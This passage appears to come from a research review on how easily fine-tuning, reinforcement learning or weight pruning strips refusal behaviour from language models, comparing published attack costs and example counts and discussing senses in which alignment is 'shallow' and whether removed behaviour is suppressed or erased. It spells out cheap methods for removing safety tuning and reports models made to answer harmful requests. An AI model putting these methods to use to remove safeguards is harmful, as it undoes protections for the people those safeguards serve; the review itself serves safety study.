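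Lermen and colleagues kept their dataset private, but Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, put its size at about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, 500 times as many as in the smallest run by Qi and colleagues. Lermen and colleagues wanted to show that the attack was affordable and reported no search for the smallest dataset that would work, so the difference doesn't mean that a larger model needs more data.

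In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models from three companies, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They trained the models for three epochs on datasets with 100 harmful examples and scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with a judge that grades answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). The most effective of their attacks brought every model in the main comparison to a score of 0.8 or more. Two of the three services screened customers' training data.

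The average job cost $50, at least 250 times what Qi and colleagues had paid. The larger volume of training, rather than stronger safeguards, probably accounts for nearly all of the difference. The harmful examples were a small part of a dataset of about 5,000, so three epochs meant processing roughly 15,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 50 in the twenty-cent run.

Testing a single attack would again have given only a loose upper bound on how hard it is to remove refusal. GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 when Murphy and colleagues trained it on plain harmful examples, but more than twice that when they used a different kind of data with the same number of harmful examples. In separate tests on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found that as few as ten harmful examples could remove refusal almost entirely.

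Murphy and colleagues measured the MMLU scores of four OpenAI models after the strongest attacks. Three scored roughly the same as before, while GPT-4.1 mini got worse. They acknowledge that StrongREJECT checks whether an answer is direct and detailed, but not whether it is correct. Their results are therefore better evidence of the models' willingness to help than of how much harm the help could do.

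### Open-weight models since 2025

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models published in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought the refusal rate on these requests close to 0% with only "mild hyperparameter tuning", meaning small adjustments to the training settings. The model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up.

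OpenAI doesn't say how many examples or steps it took to remove refusal from gpt-oss-120b, so the result can't be compared directly with the others. The company assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, but that budget also covered further training to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. After that training, the model was still weaker overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach that level either.

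OpenAI therefore based its case for release on what the model could do without its refusals. On one biology test, the safety-tuned version scored zero because it declined to answer, so a developer relying on that score would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion weights, each on a single prompt. One was gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model. Its rate of harmful compliance rose from 13% to 93% on Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request. The prompt was relatively mild and belonged to only one kind of harm, yet the model became more compliant in nearly all the others. On StrongREJECT the rate rose from zero to only 46%, so the same model could look thoroughly or only partly unaligned depending on the test.

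The model improved slightly or moderately on four of six ability tests. It did worse on the other two, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 0.69 to 0.59. That drop of about 14% is more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow, although their limit applies to a test of knowledge and reasoning. Russinovich and colleagues multiply the rate of harmful compliance by the share of ability retained to get a single score. Averaged over all 15 models, this score was 79% with one prompt, almost the same as the 81% with a much larger set.

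The count of one prompt isn't comparable with the count of ten examples, because the prompt came with no example answer to copy. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, and the scores for its own answers carry information about what the trainer wants, which a count of prompts leaves out. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of the work for security professionals, also cautions that the finding doesn't mean current alignment methods are ineffective, since they reduce harmful output in many real deployments.

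Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, also used supervised fine-tuning and varied the number of harmful examples from 5 to 100. They tested six open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and repeated each run three times. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, they refused 0% to 6%, and a separate classifier rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe. The smallest number of examples that had an effect varied by model.

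One candidate, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, was excluded because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful requests to begin with. Its reversal cost would have been close to zero, reflecting how little refusal training it had received more than how well that training held.

Treating every answer without a refusal as harmful would also overstate what the attack achieved in these experiments. Across all the conditions that Lee and colleagues tested, including some with defences, the refusal detector and the safety classifier disagreed about 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of those cases, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the answer safe.

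Few measurements cover the latest open-weight models. Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 but used models from 2024, and none of the 15 models in the Microsoft study came out in 2026. All of these models are also small by current standards. Thinking Machines Lab lets customers fine-tune models with up to a trillion weights, 50 times as many as the largest model in the Microsoft study.

### Whether size or generation changes the cost

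Volkov estimates that removing safety tuning took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard methods took five minutes and less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. Newer methods cut the time to about one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. The models' scores on exam-style tests barely changed.

Most of this is due to better training software. Volkov reused existing datasets, including the one with about 5,000 pairs, so the time fell but the amount of data did not. The prices for a 70-billion-weight model, $200 and then $2.50 a year later, are not directly comparable, because the first was an upper limit that included generating the data and the second covers only the GPU.

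Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on datasets of 5,000 examples, including 25 to 100 harmful ones. Larger models generally became more harmful from the same data. After five epochs, the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.063 more for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. The standard error was 0.020, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the score would rise by about 0.15 more for a model ten times larger, which is a moderate effect.

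The experiment fixed the amount of training and measured the resulting harm, so it suggests that safety tuning takes less training to undo in larger models but doesn't show how much less. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models appeared to be less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may result from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually easy to corrupt, making the others look resistant by comparison.

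Bowen and colleagues leave open why safety tuning is generally easier to reverse in larger models. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, whatever the subject. If that is the whole explanation, reversal takes fewer examples in larger models because all fine-tuning does, and their safety tuning need not be any shallower. Safety tuning might instead be particularly easy to remove from large models. Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether the trend is steeper for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Without that comparison, the trend is weak evidence about how deep alignment goes.

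Comparisons between model generations conflict. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B needed a higher learning rate than Llama 2 7B before the same harmful data removed its refusals, even though it was less safe beforehand. Murphy and colleagues found signs of the opposite in commercial models. A mostly harmless dataset corrupted Gemini 2.0 Flash much more easily than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Switching to entirely harmful data added around 50 percentage points to the older model's harmfulness, but only 10 to 20 to the newer one's, which was already near the top of the scale. Two pairs of models, each with its own changes in size and training, are too few to establish a trend.

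Since 2023, supervised fine-tuning on between ten and 100 harmful examples has been enough to remove most refusals from models without special defences, and no one has shown that the number needed is steadily rising or falling. The table gives the main results, which come from different tests and so can't be used to rank the models by how well they resist this fine-tuning.

| Study | Model | Training data | Outcome | Abilities |
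|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | Harmfulness rate 1.8% → 88.8% | Not in main results |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 harmful examples | Harmfulness rate 0.3% → 50.0% | Not in main results |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca (harmless) | Harmfulness rate 0.3% → 16.1% | Not in main results |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | About 5,000 pairs | Refusals 95% → 0.6% | Kept on two tests |
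| Murphy and colleagues | Commercial models from three companies | 100 harmful examples among about 5,000 | StrongREJECT score of 0.8 or more | MMLU kept in three of four OpenAI models |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Not stated | Refusals near 0% | GPQA kept |
| Russinovich and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1 prompt, with scored answers | Harmful compliance 13% → 93% | Better on four tests, worse on two |
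| Lee and colleagues | Six models, 7 to 14 billion weights | 100 harmful examples | Refusals 91–100% → 0–6% | Coherence checked |

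## Depth: different senses in which alignment can change a model

Researchers use "shallow" to mean several different things, and a low reversal cost can be evidence of shallow alignment only if the word has a definite meaning. Some mean that safety tuning moved the model's outputs only slightly away from the base model's, or that it changed only the first few tokens of an answer. Others mean that it left the model's internal computations unchanged, or that refusal depends on a small share of the weights. Depth could also be defined as the number of bits that safety tuning adds. A model can be shallow by one of these definitions and deep by another, and they don't all predict the same reversal cost.

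### Distance between outputs

The most direct comparison is between the probabilities that a safety-tuned model and its base model give to the next token. Researchers usually measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position $t$ in an answer, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

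Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi$ gives each model's probabilities, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly and has no upper limit. Suppose the base model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal word 10% of the time, and the tuned model does 99% of the time. If we treat every other opening as a single alternative, the divergence is $0.99\log_2(0.99/0.1)+0.01\log_2(0.01/0.9)$, or about 3.2 bits.

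Researchers can estimate the divergence between whole answers by having the tuned model write many answers, adding up the divergences at each position in an answer, and averaging the totals. This average contains little information about how the model continues harmful text, because a model that nearly always refuses rarely writes any. Two models could both refuse 99.9% of harmful requests and have almost the same average, even if one would recover from a harmful opening and the other would continue it.

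### How many tokens deep

Token depth is how far into an answer the tuned model's probabilities continue to differ from the base model's. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines shallow alignment by two conditions. Up to some position $t_1$, the tuned model's probabilities closely match the data used for safety tuning. After some later position $t_2$, its probabilities differ from the base model's by less than a chosen tolerance. The smallest such $t_2$ is a reasonable definition of token depth.

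The idea comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) by Qi, Panda and colleagues, which has the same lead author as the 2023 experiments on ten harmful examples. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a model that no longer refused. At each position in those answers, they computed the divergence between the tuned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and of Google's Gemma 7B. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

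Safety tuning can work by changing only the first few tokens of an answer, because the opening largely determines what follows. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety tuning mostly had to make it start one.

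Qi and colleagues think ordinary training does little to make a model safer beyond the opening of an answer. The example answers people write don't start helping with a harmful request and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. Consistent with this, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned Llama model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

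They then tracked fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples token by token. The loss was highest on the first tokens of each answer, because the tuned model assigned them the lowest probability. The gradients were therefore also largest at those positions, and the probabilities there moved furthest from the original model's. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

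Training on harmless data had a similar but weaker effect. Ten steps on summaries of conversations raised the harmfulness rate to 22.1%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only slightly further, to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that chat models tend to open with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the summaries start without one. Training a model to drop the phrase produces large gradients on the opening tokens, which may disturb the refusals that begin at the same positions. This hypothesis would explain why so much of the damage comes early in training.

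### Extending safety past the first tokens

To test whether greater token depth makes safety tuning harder to undo, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the target was an ordinary refusal. The other half of the time, they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. To preserve the model's abilities, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

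The training increased token depth. The model diverged more from the base model at later positions, and it continued with a harmful answer after 40 harmful tokens only 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original and extended models on the same datasets. They repeated the runs with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first ten steps. The table shows the harmfulness rate at the end of each run.

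| Data for further training | Original | Extended | Original, with warm-up | Extended, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmful examples tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
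| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

The extended model held up better in nearly every case, so token depth seems to have some effect on reversal, though only a modest one for deliberate attacks. Although the model had learned to recover from up to 100 tokens of harmful text, 100 harmful examples still brought it to the worst possible score on more than half of the test requests. With the trigger phrase and a warm-up, it did slightly worse than the original model.

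Much of the apparently larger improvement on harmless data depends on the training schedule. When the original model was trained on conversation summaries, adding a warm-up alone cut its rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, which left little for greater token depth to improve.

The figures also don't show how much more fine-tuning it would take to undo the extended model's safety training. The attack with 100 harmful examples lasted 25 epochs at a batch size of 64, or roughly 40 to 50 steps. With a threshold of 50%, both models failed within those steps. At 80%, only the original did, and the extended model might have needed a few more steps or many more. The extended model had also received extra safety training, half of it on ordinary refusals, which may account for part of its advantage. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same amount of extra training without the harmful openings.

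A second experiment gives stronger evidence that ordinary fine-tuning works through the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues changed the training objective to penalise large shifts from the original model's probabilities, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly on the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. With the weak penalty at every position, it was 86.2%. The result depended on a warm-up; without one, the rate was 29.1% even with the strong penalty. A company offering fine-tuning could impose such an objective on its customers, but this would not make safety tuning harder to undo for anyone with the weights.

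### Later work on token depth

Lyu and colleagues explain mathematically why safety tuning concentrates on the opening of a response. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict much of the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The mechanism is plausible, but the bound is useful only when the model is nearly certain of each later token. In their measurements on two Llama base models, the average probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

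They also question whether token depth is the right measure. A short harmful passage inserted into a refusal could turn the model back to harmful content, even many tokens in. They propose training models to recover from any point in an answer, since protecting a longer opening would still leave the rest exposed.

Other work suggests that training can change token depth considerably. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly a staged order of safety training and a baseline each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability from the unaligned model was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 for the staged training. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model, and the staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely.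 Even the baseline therefore had an effect well past the opening. Depth lost through fine-tuning seems harder to regain. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a method for restoring it that beat earlier ones but still failed against 44.5% of attacks that supply a harmful opening.

The divergence between a model's versions with and without safety training can peak after the start of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing before stating a decision. The resulting divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. This safeguard is deeper by position than an opening refusal. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply could become either safer or less safe, so its safety still depended heavily on one point in the text.

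### Wrappers over old abilities

Outputs alone can't show whether safety tuning replaced the computation that produces harmful answers or added something on top of it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They say a model has a capability $f$ if, for every input $x$ in a given domain, a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations) from one of its layers gives $f(x)$. Fine-tuning may then add a wrapper, a small, localised transformation $g$, so that the model computes $g(f(x))$. For refusal, $f$ would produce an answer to a harmful request and $g$ would replace it with an apology.

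They tested the idea on small models whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters in artificial strings and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

Models relied on this shortcut when b had been rare in the original training. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count a's and reduced its performance on the new task. A linear readout could still recover the number of a's from the internal activations. This suggests that fine-tuning had added a step to the old computation and left the rest in place.

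They then took models that write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. At the lower of two learning rates, none of three fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of the internal information about twists, and the models relearned to write twists faster than a model that had never seen any learned to write them.

These experiments show that fine-tuning can produce a wrapper, but not that it always does. At higher learning rates, fine-tuning changed the internal computation of some models. The models were also tiny and had no safety tuning, so applying the result to refusal in a large assistant is an extrapolation. The definition of a capability is also fairly broad, since it includes information that a linear readout can recover even if the rest of the model no longer uses it. The experiments that removed neurons are therefore more convincing than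 the readouts alone.

Alignment can also go deeper in a model's internal representations than in its outputs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models keep assessing harm internally throughout an answer, even while writing harmful text. The researchers could read this assessment clearly after inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model whose alignment looks shallow from its token-by-token outputs may therefore have learned to recognise harm throughout an answer without learning to act on it.

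### How many weights refusal depends on

The last sense of depth is the share of a model's weights that refusal needs. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in Llama 2's chat models by an estimate of how much setting it to zero would change the loss on refusals. They did the same for ordinary instructions, then looked for weights that mattered for refusal but not for general ability. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, made the models stop refusing almost entirely.

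The model's loss of ability was not negligible. The original 7B model had an average accuracy of 0.58 on six tests, and the researchers accepted pruned models that stayed above 0.5. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusal, without sparing those needed for other tasks, reduced accuracy to about 0.35. An accepted model could therefore have lost up to about a third as much accuracy as one pruned this way. The researchers also detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the apparent compliance may have been useless text.

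Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily, but their own test counts against a simple version of that explanation. They froze the weights most important for refusal and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. With nothing frozen, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests after training on 10 examples and 94% after 100. With about two-thirds of the weights frozen, it complied with 23% and 89%. Freezing those weights weakened the 10-example attack but barely affected the 100-example one, probably because fine-tuning bypassed the frozen weights by changing others.

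The word "depth" suggests a measure of how many weights safety tuning changed, but the scores identify the weights on which refusal depends in the finished model. Measuring how many weights changed would require a comparison with the base model. Training could alter every weight and still leave refusal dependent on a few of them.

Later studies give reason to doubt that refusal has a fixed location. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) located the weights behind refusal separately with each of ten datasets. They measured overlap as the number of weights found in all ten sets divided by the number found in at least one. With Wei and colleagues' scoring method, the overlap was only 0.15 to 0.26 after they excluded weights needed for general ability. Datasets on similar kinds of harm tended to give more similar sets of weights.

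That is low for a method that is supposed to find one stable region, but far above chance, since ten random selections of 3% of the weights would have practically no weights in common. Refusal probably has a small common core and a larger part that varies with the request, although Li and colleagues also suggest that other neurons may take over when researchers freeze some of them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) likewise found no separate region for safety. The directions in weight space that strongly affected safety also strongly affected usefulness.

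### Two imaginary models

None of these properties determines the reversal cost, so it should be possible for safety tuning to change a model's internals thoroughly and still be very easy to undo. Suppose a developer retrains every layer of a model to analyse each request for possible harm, including who might be affected and whether there are safer ways to help. The analysis produces a harm score $h(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if $s\times h(x)$ is above 0.5, where $s$ is a single weight with the value 1. Setting $s$ to 0 stops the model from ever refusing and leaves it otherwise working as before.

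The model kept its ability to write harmful answers all along, so one could object that this is only an elaborate wrapper. But that objection concerns how much safety tuning removed, rather than how much it added. Setting $s$ to 0 undoes the refusals and leaves nearly everything else the developer added in place, so the low reversal cost does not indicate how much the model learned about harm.

Real models may partly resemble this one. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning, training on a single safe example restored refusal to its earlier level, however many harmful examples came before. If harmful fine-tuning had destroyed what safety tuning built, one example should not be enough to rebuild it, but a switch would be easy to flip back and forth. The result is also compatible with shallow alignment, because a base model can already continue a refusal, and the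 one example might only have taught the model to start refusals again.

Suppose a second developer adds a thin filter to a base model that recognises harmful requests and returns a fixed apology, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The developer then rewrites the weights so that every attempt at further training stalls, without changing any output. This model's alignment is shallow in its mechanism and in the number of tokens it affects, but its refusals are extremely hard to undo by training.

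Rosati and colleagues took a model with 360 million weights whose safeguard was to return nothing when a request was harmful. Ten steps of fine-tuning raised its harmfulness above 70%. They then protected it with SpecDef, their defence that makes training break down. The safeguard was no deeper than before, but to make fine-tuning work again they had to enlarge the protected model by a factor of about four, or about ten at the strongest setting.

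SpecDef also blocks training on harmless data, so the high cost of removing refusal reflects how hard it is to teach the model anything. Comparing that cost with the cost of an unrelated change, such as teaching the model a new answer format, would show this.

Part of the inference holds if depth is defined as the ability to keep safety properties after further training, which Qi and colleagues mention as another possible sense of the word. The protected filter would then count as deep and the model with the switch as shallow. But easy reversal would show shallow alignment only by definition, and would not be evidence about what safety tuning did to the model's outputs, mechanisms or weights.

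## Suppressed or erased: what the speed of relearning shows

A low reversal cost may still be good evidence for the narrower claim that something training removed from a model's behaviour is still stored in the model. Psychologists have used relearning this way since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, a difference known as savings. If nothing had survived from the first learning, relearning should take just as long, so savings mean that something was left.

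Neural networks also show savings: they relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations going back to the 1980s. Some early networks even regained forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones.

### The control that savings require

For a network, one way to write savings is

$$\text{savings}=\frac{N_{\text{never}}-N_{\text{relearn}}}{N_{\text{never}}}$$

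Here $N_{\text{relearn}}$ is the number of training steps a model needs to regain an ability it seems to have lost, and $N_{\text{never}}$ is the number needed by a comparable model that never had the ability. If a model relearns in 40 steps, its savings are 90% when the comparison model takes 400 steps and zero when the comparison model also takes 40. The measurements of refusal described earlier give only $N_{\text{relearn}}$.

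Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, show how much the choice of comparison model matters. They imitated international adoption by training speech-recognition models on German and then switching abruptly to French. The models' accuracy on German soon fell to 25.9%, about what they would have scored without the audio. When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French. Early exposure to any related language might have helped, so the researchers also tested models that had started with English. The German-first models needed 12.8% fewer steps than those, so most of the saving came from German.

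The researchers then swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process raw sound before the network distinguishes speech sounds. The network had therefore mainly retained a sensitivity to low-level features of German speech rather than a hidden ability to understand German. Faster relearning shows that some earlier learning remains, but further tests like this one are needed to identify it.

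Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, applied the same logic to single facts in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. One copy of the model learned invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A control copy saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together. After both had trained on about 3,000 other facts, the first copy relearned the original facts in about 0.69 fewer steps than the control needed to learn them, a saving of roughly 18% of the four or so steps that entirely new facts required. A copy that had learned a wrong answer to the same question had no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. The forgetting was only partial, however, and the first copy still slightly favoured the right answers before relearning began.

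The comparison can also give the opposite result. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators trained to forget one class of image with a control that had never seen that class. After 50 steps of retraining on 20 examples, the generators trained on handwritten digits produced fewer images of that class than the control did, while those trained on celebrity faces produced more. Without the control, both results would have looked like partial recovery.

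### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

To interpret relearning speed, researchers need to compare it with independent measurements of the network's internals. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in small language models trained on an artificial grammar. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels of rules, producing a sequence of 16 symbols. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work as synonyms. After pretraining the models on the full grammar, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six. They left the other three out of the data but didn't penalise them.

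At first, half of the expansions in the models' output were ones that the researchers had deleted. That share quickly fell to nearly zero, starting with the rules at the bottom of the tree. But the activations for a deleted expansion stayed almost identical to those for its synonyms, and the models could still read text written with deleted rules and predict how it should continue. These abilities deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

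Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how the weights move. While a model is learning to avoid the deleted rules, the gradient pushes its weights steadily in one direction, so $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ move them a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Afterwards the updates are mostly noise and partly cancel out, so the distance grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is then

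$$t_{\text{suppress}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{erase}}\propto\frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

With a learning rate one third as high, suppression should take three times as long and erasure nine times as long. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented erasure without affecting suppression.

The researchers then retrained models on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of expansions again, and compared this with the number a randomly initialised network needed. When retraining began after the models had stopped using the deleted rules but before the internal representations faded, the rules at the upper three levels came back faster than the random network learned them, with the largest advantage at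 the root. From the latest starting point, when the representations had gone, only the root rules still came back faster.

For most of the grammar, the network relearned rules faster than it would have from scratch while it still represented them, and it lost this advantage when the representations disappeared. But slow relearning does not show that a rule was erased. The bottom-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while the network still represented them accurately. A randomly initialized network learns those rules in very few steps, whereas a fine-tuned one first has to undo its suppression.

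Longer fine-tuning also made relearning slower, and this slowdown began well before the representations started to fade. Further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, so retraining had more to reverse. An increase in relearning time can therefore mean stronger suppression of something that is still fully stored. This part of the study used a single random seed, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact times.

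In a second experiment, which used real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on passages that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It practically stopped writing French within 100 steps. When they reintroduced French at about that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more of English, it took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had never been trained on French took to learn it.

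That control model, pretrained only on English, still learned French from less data than a randomly initialised one. If the only control had been randomly initialised, the benefit of English pretraining would have been mistaken for retained knowledge of French. The grammar experiment has this weakness because its control had learned none of the rules. A network trained from the start on only the kept rules would be a fairer control, and the root's lasting advantage over it might be smaller.

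It is also unclear how well the two timescales describe larger models. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use a single formatting style, they found a similar separation in only some cases.

### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for forgetting that a little training can undo, and one of its motivating experiments tested refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat originally resisted all the harmful requests in a standard test. After training on the ten examples of total obedience devised by Qi and colleagues, it resisted none. The researchers then trained it for ten epochs on ten refusals written by the original model, and it resisted about 99% of the requests.

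They thought it implausible that ten examples could wipe out training on about 100,000 safety examples, and the quick recovery supports this view. How much of that speed counts as savings depends on how fast a model with no safety tuning learns to refuse. In LIMA, a few refusals in the training data taught a base model to respond safely to most sensitive prompts. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but even a model that was never safety-tuned seems to need few examples to learn refusal.

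Palit and colleagues looked for the mechanism in models that learn facts about invented people, such as their home towns. They split the possible answers into two halves and pretrained a model on people whose answers came from both. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first-half facts collapsed, then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, even though the old ones never reappeared in training. Recall then declined slowly and did not recover.

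The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Fine-tuning moved their internal representations in the same direction, towards the half of the vocabulary that contained the new answers, and left their relative positions largely intact. When the researchers subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's outputs, only the slow decline remained. That decline came from small changes specific to each fact that accumulated over time.

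Something similar happened in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. Removing one direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the facts that fine-tuning had hidden, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. In one condition, where the model was trained on new facts about real products, the old facts never came back on their own, but the same edit restored most of them, so a loss that looks permanent can still be suppression rather than erasure.

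These results fit those of Luo and colleagues, in that the model quickly loses access to its knowledge before it slowly loses the knowledge itself. They also show how thousands of facts can disappear and return together with little training when a single shared change hides them.

### Tests of unlearning

Relearning has become a standard test of machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the knowledge from the weights. Each network learned to recognise several clauses, which are combinations of inputs that must all be true, and then unlearned one.

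They compared three methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on everything else. The table gives the median number of epochs before the network again recognised the clause 80% of the time, with a limit of 60 epochs. A weight distance of 0 means the weights encoding the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means their direction is unrelated to the earlier one.

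| Method | Weight distance | Retrained on the lost clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37, in under half of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | Not reached | Not reached |

The distilled network had never learned the clause, so it serves as an approximate control. The networks from the other two methods needed about 59% and 41% fewer epochs than its 17, which is consistent with their nearly unchanged weights. But the distilled network also succeeded in every run when it trained directly on the clause, so someone who saw only that result could easily conclude that the clause had been there all along. Retraining on the other clauses separated the methods much more clearly, because that data could not teach the missing clause.

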